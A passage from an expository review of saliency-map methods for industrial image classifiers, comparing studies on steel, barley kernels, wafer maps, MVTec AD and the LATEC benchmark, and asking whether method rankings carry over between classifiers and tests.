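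If ROAD matched the measurements on most classifiers, engineers could use it for similar plates without scratching more of them. If no test matched the measurements, engineers would do better to photograph altered parts whenever a decision depends on the answer. Either result would apply only to removing whole features. A team would need plates with scratches of several depths to learn how the classifier responds to slightly fainter ones. The plain gradient does badly when whole regions disappear, but it might do much better there.

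## Does a ranking of methods carry over to another classifier?

Finding the best saliency method for one classifier takes work, whether a team scratches its own plates or runs perturbation tests, so it would help if the same method were also best for the next classifier. Published comparisons on industrial images give some idea of how likely that is, though most cover one or two classifiers and few use the same test.

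### Steel, coatings and castings

Lorentz and colleagues cut photographs of steel sheets into patches of 256 by 256 pixels and trained ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, to recognise four kinds of defect. They then scored six saliency methods on 1,984 defective patches. The usual share of heat inside the marked defect didn't suit them, because it treats heat right beside a defect as no better than heat in a far corner. Heat close to a defect can still draw an inspector's eye to it. Their distance pointing game therefore gives stray heat more weight the further it is from the defect. For a marked region $A$ and a map with non-negative values $R_j$,

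$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_{j\in A}R_j}{\sum_{j\in A}R_j+\sum_{j\notin A}d_jR_j}$$

where $d_j$ is the distance from pixel $j$ to the nearest marked pixel, divided by the diagonal of the image.

The two 4 by 4 maps from the discussion of localisation tests show the effect. $H_1$ has 16 units of heat inside the mask and 4 in a corner, where $d_j$ is 0.25, so it scores $16/17=0.94$ instead of 0.80. The nearly uniform map $H_2$ rises from 0.29 to 0.67. On a steel patch, a completely uniform map would score about 0.28 if the defect filled a centred square 64 pixels wide, and about 0.76 if the square were 128 pixels wide. Lorentz and colleagues report no such control, which makes their median scores hard to judge:

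| Method | Median score |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.834 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.833 |
| SmoothGrad, 100 copies | 0.806 |
| Score-CAM | 0.798 |
| DeepLIFT, black reference | 0.766 |
| Plain gradient | 0.678 |
| DeepLIFT, blurred reference | 0.456 |

Score-CAM masks the image with each feature map in turn and weights each map by the resulting class score. DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those for a reference image. The paper's text names DeepLIFT with a black reference as the best method, which doesn't fit these figures.

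Settings made more difference than the choice among the leading methods. Switching DeepLIFT's reference from black to blurred lowered its score by 0.31. SmoothGrad with 100 copies scored 0.57 when the software rescaled the whole range of values, including negatives, and 0.81 when it first set the negative values to zero. The team also found that a SmoothGrad noise level of 20%, within the published range that looked best on everyday photographs, was unsuitable for steel, so they used 2%.

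At Bosch, Forcher and colleagues measured noise and speed as well as sensitivity. To measure noise, they blurred each heatmap and computed its structural similarity to the original, assuming that speckled maps change most. Guided backpropagation scored 0.880, the plain gradient 0.668 and the deconvolutional network 0.358. The plain gradient was nearly twice as fast as either of the others. The noise score is a poor way to break a tie between the gradient and guided backpropagation, because a blank map would get a perfect 1.

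In *Interpretability of Deep Learning Models for Visual Defect Detection*, Elion, Tabti and Budynek compared saliency methods using example maps and computing times. They trained VGG16 and a vision transformer on photographs of metal castings and hot-rolled steel strip, and both networks were at least 98.7% accurate on both collections. They recommend Grad-CAM over occlusion for VGG16, because it was faster and its highlights were tighter. For the transformer, they recommend a class-specific version of LRP over attention rollout, which can't explain a particular class.

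Tight highlights don't show that Grad-CAM was more faithful. An occlusion map of a casting took only about three times as long as a single classification, so the team may have moved the occluding patch in large steps, which would itself produce loose highlights. They may also have run many positions in parallel. The maps suggested that the network wrongly rejected one sound casting because of the lighting, but the team didn't change the lighting to check.

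### Barley kernels

In *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024), Tětková, Dreier and colleagues ran a much broader comparison on barley. They trained two small convolutional networks of the same design. One recognised pink fusarium, a fungal infection that turns kernels pink, and the other recognised "skinned" kernels, which have lost part of their husk. Both were about 96% accurate. They compared 13 saliency methods, counting three settings of LRP separately, and a map that averages the others.

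They used twelve measures. Six check whether a map responds sensibly when the image becomes brighter, rotates or changes in some other simple way. Four cover stability, complexity, pixel flipping and IROF. The last two measure overlap with areas that one annotator had marked. These are some of the overall ranks:

| Method | Pink fusarium | Skinned |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, epsilon and alpha-1 rules | 1 | 1 |
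| LRP, epsilon and alpha-2 rules | 4 | 4 |
| LRP, epsilon and gamma rules | 7 | 13 |
| SHAP | 2 | 5 |
| LIME | 6 | 2 |
| Occlusion | 12 | 3 |
| Guided backpropagation | 5 | 10 |
| Averaged map | 9 | 7 |
| Plain gradient | 14 | 14 |

The rank correlation between the two full lists is 0.51. Changing the defect moved occlusion from twelfth place to third, even though the camera, crop and network design stayed the same. On skinned kernels, LRP ranked either first or second to last, depending on which rules it used.

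The winning version of LRP passes only positive contributions through the convolutional layers. Sixt and colleagues had warned that maps from such rules depend little on the class. Only two of the twelve measures, pixel flipping and IROF, test faithfulness, so a method can win this comparison mainly by producing stable maps that match the annotator's marks, and this version of LRP matched them best for both defects.

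The way the team combined the measures also favours some methods. They used the mean reciprocal rank, which for a method $m$ with ranks $r_1,\dots,r_N$ is

$$\mathrm{MRR}(m)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i(m)}$$

They computed the score within each of the three groups of measures, and then again across the groups. The formula favors a method that ranks very high in one group over one that ranks fairly high in all of them. For example, a method that comes first in one group and last of 14 in the other two gets 0.38, while one that comes fourth in all three gets 0.25.

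This formula may have hurt the averaged map. Tětková and colleagues converted every map to the same distribution of values, because the methods' scales differ widely, and then took the mean at each pixel. The averaged map beat a randomly chosen method on many measures and beat every individual method on some. They attribute its middling overall rank to missing scores they had to fill in, but a method that does fairly well on every measure would rank poorly under this formula anyway. They call averaging a relatively safe choice for people who have no time to compare methods. It is safe only if most of the methods are sound, because the average also includes their shared errors.

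In the paper's most useful experiment, Tětková and colleagues treated the annotator's marks as a heatmap and ran pixel flipping on them. The marks scored 0.499 for skinned kernels but only 0.180 for pink fusarium (higher is better). So the network seems to use roughly what the annotator marked on skinned kernels, but something else on infected ones. The researchers suggest that infected kernels often have other diseases too and look unhealthy all over. For pink fusarium, a heatmap's agreement with the marks is therefore weak evidence that it is faithful. Any team with defect outlines could run this check before using them to score heatmaps.

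### Wafer maps

The most thorough industrial comparison uses wafer maps, diagrams of a silicon wafer that mark each chip as working or failed. The pattern of failed chips, such as a ring around the edge, helps engineers identify the production step that went wrong. Jia and colleagues used a public collection of 172,950 labelled maps, divided into eight defect patterns and a "none" class that holds about 85% of the maps. They resized the maps to 64 by 64 pixels and kept wafers from the same manufacturing lot in the same data split, so that no network was tested on near-copies of its training images.

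They trained four networks, three times each with different random seeds. ResNet18 (with added attention modules) and DenseNet121 are convolutional. ViT-Tiny is a plain vision transformer, and Swin-Tiny is a transformer that shrinks its feature maps from stage to stage, much as a convolutional network does. Jia and colleagues paired each network with the method they considered most natural for it and tested 594 wafers per network, setting removed pixels to zero:

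| Network | Balanced accuracy | Method | Deletion AUC | Insertion AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.901 | Grad-CAM | 0.495 | 0.534 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.901 | Grad-CAM | 0.525 | 0.511 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.822 | Grad-CAM | 0.432 | 0.480 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.799 | Attention rollout | 0.211 | 0.693 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for the nine classes. The least accurate network, ViT-Tiny, had by far the best deletion score, and the four networks ranked in the same order for every seed. The order also held for the 140 wafers that all four networks classified correctly, so ViT-Tiny's mistakes don't explain the gap.

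The controls are more revealing than the main result. These deletion scores come from one training run per network:

| Network | Paired method | Random order | RISE | Paired method, blur fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |

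On the two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and DenseNet121, Grad-CAM was no better than choosing pixels to remove at random. RISE was about five times better than random on ResNet18 and four times better on DenseNet121. So the networks did rely on a fairly small set of pixels, and Grad-CAM failed to find it.

The Grad-CAM maps explained little about individual wafers. On ResNet18, Grad-CAM produced nearly the same blob in the upper left for all nine classes. On DenseNet121, the blob was usually in one of the lower corners. The maps had looked more varied than they were because the wafer's pattern showed through the semi-transparent overlay. On one wafer with failed chips in the centre, DenseNet121's Grad-CAM map highlighted the lower left, while occlusion highlighted the centre. Someone who had followed the castings study's advice would have dropped occlusion and kept Grad-CAM.

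Low resolution may explain most of this. Swin-Tiny's last feature map has only 2 by 2 positions for an image of 64 by 64 pixels. The standard versions of ResNet18 and DenseNet121 shrink an image by the same factor of 32, so Grad-CAM could probably show only which quarter of the wafer mattered. That would not be enough to locate a ring, which runs through all four quarters. ViT-Tiny divides the wafer into 16 by 16 patches, and RISE used masks with 8 by 8 cells.

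### Matching the method to the network

Jia and colleagues explain the results differently. Their native-readout hypothesis is that a method's faithfulness under a given perturbation test is limited by how far its calculation departs from the way the network itself reaches a decision. Attention rollout stays close to the network's process because it uses the attention weights that carry information to the class token, while Grad-CAM departs further because it reconstructs importance from gradients. Jia and colleagues also count coarse resolution as part of this departure.

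They derived five predictions from the hypothesis. Direct methods should do better on deletion and insertion. The order of the networks should have little to do with their accuracy, and that order should be the same for every seed. Applying RISE to all the networks should remove most of the gap. Swin-Tiny should suit Grad-CAM even though it is a transformer, because its feature maps keep a spatial layout. The wafer results fit the first four predictions well but support the fifth only weakly, since Grad-CAM on Swin-Tiny was only slightly better than random.

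The team tried other explanations of ViT-Tiny to separate the effect of the network from that of the method. Grad-CAM had a deletion AUC of 0.492, about the same as random, and attention from the last layer alone had 0.367. Rollout, which follows attention through all twelve layers, had 0.211. From these figures, they attribute about 42% of rollout's advantage to reading attention directly and 52% to following it through every layer.

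The 42% depends on a questionable use of Grad-CAM. ViT-Tiny classifies an image from the class token alone, so the patch tokens that come out of the last layer don't affect the class score, and their gradients are zero. A Grad-CAM map computed from them is blank and can't rank pixels. Jia and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the last layer, and the example they print is blank. An earlier layer might have worked much better. Poolpol and colleagues also used a vision transformer, on breast scans, and Grad-CAM did better than rollout on deletion there, although the maps of both looked scattered. The comparison between last-layer attention and full rollout is sounder, because both use the same network and the same grid.

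Rollout's advantage also depended on what replaced the pixels. When the team blurred them instead of setting them to zero, ResNet18 with Grad-CAM came first, followed by DenseNet121, ViT-Tiny and Swin-Tiny. The paper's abstract says the order reversed, which is roughly right, since the two transformers went from the top to the bottom. Jia and colleagues suggest that blurring a compact cluster leaves enough of it for the network to recognise, which penalises maps that mark exactly that cluster. They prefer zero because it represents the background around the wafer.

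Filling with zero has a drawback too, because it leaves holes in the wafer that real wafers never have. A better replacement, which the team didn't try, would be to mark each removed chip as working, so that the result looks like an ordinary wafer with fewer failures. This would also test RISE more fairly, since its masks set pixels to zero just as the main deletion test does. There is no blur-fill score for RISE or for a random order, so nobody knows whether any method beat chance with that fill.

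### From wafers to photographs of products

Jia and colleagues repeated the audit on MVTec AD, a public collection of photographs of 15 kinds of products and materials, including carpet, leather and transistors. This time they started from networks pretrained on everyday photographs and trained them to distinguish good items from defective ones. They ran one seed and tested 200 defective items:

| Network | Deletion AUC, paired method | Deletion AUC, RISE | Insertion AUC, RISE | IoU with defect, paired method |
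|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.413 | 0.886 | 0.905 | 0.133 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.509 | 0.709 | 0.927 | 0.102 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.671 | 0.938 | 0.937 | 0.141 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.770 | 0.656 | 0.792 | 0.244 |

The ranking changed almost completely. Attention rollout on ViT-Tiny went from the best deletion score among the paired methods to the worst. RISE had beaten every paired method on wafers, but here it lost to Grad-CAM on all three networks paired with Grad-CAM. Swin-Tiny behaved like the convolutional networks, as the hypothesis predicts. But the hypothesis also implies that rollout should suit ViT-Tiny, and RISE did better there. Jia and colleagues think the match between method and network may matter less because the pretrained networks represent images so differently. They acknowledge that they can't distinguish this from other explanations with their data, such as ViT-Tiny's lower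 accuracy.

RISE may have failed for a simpler reason. For DenseNet121, its deletion AUC was 0.938 and its insertion AUC 0.937, so the network must have kept a very high probability for "defective" through nearly the whole of both tests, even with most of the photograph missing. The network may treat a blanked-out patch as a defect, as the textile network in Pereira's thesis did with black patches. RISE compares probabilities across masked images, so it has little information about which regions matter if the network classifies almost every masked image as defective. This would also explain why finer masks brought no consistent improvement. The team could test this idea by running the deletion test on good items and checking whether the network starts to classify them as defective.

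ViT-Tiny's maps overlapped best with the defects despite having the worst deletion score among the paired methods. The overlap figures are hard to interpret because the team counted the brighter half of each map as highlighted. If a defect covers 5% of a photograph, even a perfect map then has an IoU of about 0.10. The defect outlines are also a plausibility mask, like those for steel and barley. *IG2* (2024), which introduces a variant of Integrated Gradients, uses the same kind of mask for wafers. It compares its maps with outlines based on expert knowledge and labels those outlines ground truth, but Jia and colleagues, who use the same wafer collection, state that the collection has no pixel-level ground truth.

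The industrial comparisons have produced these winners:

| Images | Classifier | Methods | Test | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel sheets | ResNet-18 | Gradient, SmoothGrad, DeepLIFT, three CAM methods | Distance pointing game | Grad-CAM++, just ahead of Grad-CAM |
| Coated rings | Enlarged ResNet50 | Gradient, guided backpropagation, deconvolutional network | Sensitivity, noise, speed | No clear winner |
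| Castings, steel strip | VGG16 | Occlusion, Grad-CAM | Look and speed | Grad-CAM |
| Castings, steel strip | Vision transformer | Rollout, LRP | Look and speed | LRP |
| Barley kernels | Two small convolutional networks | 13 methods and their average | Twelve measures combined | LRP with epsilon and alpha-1 rules |
| Wafer maps | Four networks | Grad-CAM or rollout, RISE | Deletion with zero fill | RISE on all four |
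| MVTec AD | Three networks with spatial feature maps | Grad-CAM, RISE | Deletion with zero fill | Grad-CAM on all three |
| MVTec AD | ViT-Tiny | Rollout, RISE | Deletion with zero fill | RISE |

The table can't show whether the images, the network or the test caused a change of winner, because most rows differ in all three.

### LATEC

A larger benchmark, LATEC, varied these factors separately. Klein, Lüth and colleagues introduced it in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) to score 17 saliency methods with 20 measures, 11 of them for faithfulness. For ordinary images, they tested every combination of three collections (everyday photographs, retina scans and aerial scenes) and three networks (two convolutional networks and a vision transformer). For each measure, they took each method's median score in each of the nine combinations, averaged the medians and ranked the methods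 by that average.

The best evidence that rankings can carry over is their main finding that, for ordinary images, the order of the methods changed little from one dataset or network to another. They conclude that a method chosen for one dataset or network can transfer well to another, provided the data aren't too different. They name two exceptions. The ranks of CAM methods varied more between networks, perhaps because the last layers of different networks represent different things. LRP's ranks differed between convolutional networks and transformers, which need different propagation rules.

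The order changed much more from test to test. These are the average ranks of some of the methods over the 11 faithfulness tests, with each method's best and worst rank:

| Method | Average | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 4.8 | 1 | 12 |
| Expected Gradients | 5.9 | 1 | 11 |
| Integrated Gradients | 7.5 | 1 | 13 |
| LRP adapted to attention | 7.5 | 1 | 17 |
| Guided backpropagation | 7.6 | 1 | 17 |
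| Grad-CAM | 8.0 | 3 | 12 |
| Attention rollout | 8.8 | 2 | 17 |
| Plain gradient | 10.7 | 6 | 15 |
| LRP | 12.5 | 1 | 16 |
| LIME | 14.7 | 9 | 17 |

Guided backpropagation came first on faithfulness correlation and last on ROAD. Klein and colleagues also checked whether a method's ranks varied significantly less across faithfulness tests than random ranks would. On average, they did in only 44% of the combinations of network and dataset. So an engineer who uses one test on two similar classifiers may well get the same winner on both, but a different winner on both with another test.

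Klein and colleagues recommend starting with Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines instead of relying on one. It did well on both faithfulness and stability, but none of the industrial comparisons above included it.

A ranking can be stable across classifiers even if the methods in it all give poor explanations. LATEC compares methods only with each other, not with a random map or another artificial control, so its top method could be little better than chance on a particular network. In the wafer audit, it took such a control, a random order, to reveal Grad-CAM's weakness. If a test is biased towards certain kinds of map, that bias will also carry over from network to network and make the ranking look more reliable than it is.

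LATEC appears to contradict the barley study, where LRP came first and LIME second on skinned kernels. Different settings may explain the gap for LRP. Klein and colleagues used epsilon and gamma rules on convolutional networks, and the version with those rules came seventh and thirteenth in the barley study. The images and the tests may both matter for LIME. Tětková and colleagues searched for a segmentation that suited kernels and made the whole background one segment. LIME did best on IROF, which removes whole segments. It did worse when they removed single pixels, because all pixels in a segment have the same score and the software has to order them at random.

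### Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on leaves and bark

One comparison has come out the same way several times. In the study of Bangla sign language, Grad-CAM beat the sharper Grad-CAM++ on all three faithfulness measures. Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *AgroVisNet*, compared the two on a small network that recognises diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd with 99.5% accuracy. Over 200 images, the Average Drop was 41.5% for Grad-CAM and 61.6% for Grad-CAM++, where lower is better. *BarkNet-Lite* (2026) reports more measures, for a network that identifies trees by their bark:

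| Map | Deletion AUC | Insertion AUC | Average Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.298 | 0.476 | 6.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.306 | 0.454 | 35.2% |
| Random order | 0.342 | 0.354 | Not reported |

The difference between Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ looks large on Average Drop, but that metric penalises compact maps. On deletion and insertion, Grad-CAM++ achieved 82% of Grad-CAM's improvement over a random order. Neither method beat the random order by much on deletion, which *BarkNet-Lite* attributes to evidence being spread across the whole trunk.

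LATEC's results point the same way, with an average faithfulness rank of 8.0 for Grad-CAM and 9.5 for Grad-CAM++. This modest finding seems to hold across quite different images, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because Ahmed and Syfullah worked on both the leaf and sign-language studies, and both studies used small convolutional networks. On steel, where the test measured overlap with marked defects, the two methods scored almost the same.

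Results on leaf disease also show how easily a new method can score better than others on one measure. *Fusion-CAM* (2026) combines gradient-based and masking-based CAM maps, and reports an Average Drop of 6.17% on plant diseases, better than the methods it was compared with. Its maps also cover more of the object, which Average Drop rewards, so the result doesn't show that Fusion-CAM ranks the regions better. The 6.17% isn't comparable with the 41.5% for Grad-CAM on radish, potato and gourd, because the networks and images were different.

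### Equally accurate networks with different maps

Even when the saliency method stays the same, a heatmap that makes sense for one network may not describe another network that does the same job equally well. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained six kinds of pretrained network, ten times each, to predict how authentic people find AI-generated images. They computed maps with Grad-CAM, LIME and a form of occlusion that uses patches of several sizes. The task is rating rather than classification, but the saliency methods work in much the same way.

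Two of the networks, DenseNet161 and Barlow Twins, predicted the ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.63 and 0.62. Maps from different kinds of network generally agreed only weakly, even when the predictions were similarly good. For several kinds of network, the maps were fairly stable from one training run to the next, but some stability is to be expected because the team kept the pretrained layers fixed and retrained only a small part at the end.

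Two networks can reach the same answer from different evidence, and faithful maps should then differ, so disagreement between maps doesn't mean that a method has failed. Re Depaolini and Hasson found signs of such a difference in two VGG networks, which predicted authenticity mainly by tracking image quality. On the wafers, ResNet18 and DenseNet121 also had different Grad-CAM maps, despite equal balanced accuracy, but comparison with the random order showed that neither set of maps had located the evidence. An engineer can't distinguish these two situations from the maps alone, and so has to check the heatmaps again after replacing a classifier with an equally accurate one, even if the method stays the same.

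### Differences that recur

The amount of computation a method needs carries over best, at least when measured in runs of the network, because it depends mostly on the method and its settings. Times in milliseconds carry over badly. Lorentz and colleagues got more than 50 Grad-CAM maps per second from a GTX 1060 graphics card, while Elion and colleagues got about 11 from a much faster card with a different network and different software. On the castings, attention rollout took 291 milliseconds although the transformer classified an image in 25, so the software may affect the time more than the formula does.

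Resolution also carries over if one counts grid positions rather than pixels. Grad-CAM's grid may have 14 by 14 positions on a photograph but 2 by 2 on a small wafer map, so "Grad-CAM is coarse" can mean that the heatmap is slightly blurry or that it is useless. *Explainable AI for Visual Inspection* (2025), a review of 75 studies, describes masking and surrogate methods as more detailed than gradient-based ones such as Grad-CAM. That depends on the settings, since RISE, a masking method, is also coarse when its masks have only 8 by 8 cells.

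A network's architecture can rule out some saliency methods. Attention rollout needs a class token that receives information from every patch, and Swin-Tiny has no such token. Grad-CAM needs a layer whose positions still affect the class score. A method that meets these requirements can still be unfaithful, as Grad-CAM was on the wafers.

The plain gradient has repeatedly scored poorly on tests that remove image regions or measure overlap with marked regions. It came last for both barley defects, second to last on steel and below average in LATEC. These tests don't measure sensitivity to small changes, which is what the gradient estimates.

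Other results seem specific to one setup. RISE and rollout both did better than Grad-CAM on wafers, but RISE did worse than Grad-CAM on MVTec AD with the same kinds of network, and rollout did worse on breast scans. LRP's rank depends on which rules it uses, and LIME's rank depends on the segments and the test. None of these results would justify choosing a method for a different inspection line without testing it there.

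### Evidence that would justify a general ranking

Establishing a general ranking would require many classifiers, because testing more images on the same few reveals little about how the methods would rank on another. Jia and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.192 to 0.231 for ViT-Tiny's deletion AUC, based on 594 wafers. They point out that these wafers come from only three training runs, so the interval describes the sample of wafers, not how another team's networks would behave. If two methods were equally good, a given one would still win on three independent classifiers in a row one time in eight, and on five in a row one time in 32.

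A test of a general ranking would need classifiers that differ in image size, kind of network, pretraining, and whether the defect is compact or spread out, because these changed which method did best in these studies. The classifiers should also differ in how they combine evidence. Schwenke and Atzmueller found that every method they analysed failed in some logical scenario, so a method that does well when one scratch decides the answer may do badly when two marks matter only together. A general ranking might therefore have to be several lists, one for each kind of problem.

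The team would need to fix each method's settings in advance, by a rule that doesn't use the test results. Otherwise the ranking would partly reflect how much effort went into tuning each method. The comparison would also need a random order, an edge detector, a blurred or shifted copy of each map, and more than one fill value. For some of the classifiers, the team should also measure the effect of real changes to the product, for example by photographing plates before and after scratching them, so that the ranking doesn't rest on perturbation tests alone.

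To test whether a ranking carries over, a team could rank the methods on all the classifiers but one, choose the leader, and see how it does on the classifier they left out, then repeat this for each classifier. Engineers could rely on the ranking if the chosen method usually came close to the best one available. If it did no better than a method picked at random, the average ranks wouldn't help them choose, however many images had gone into them. LATEC's public scores would allow a first attempt for ordinary images, but for industrial inspection someone would first have to assemble enough classifiers.
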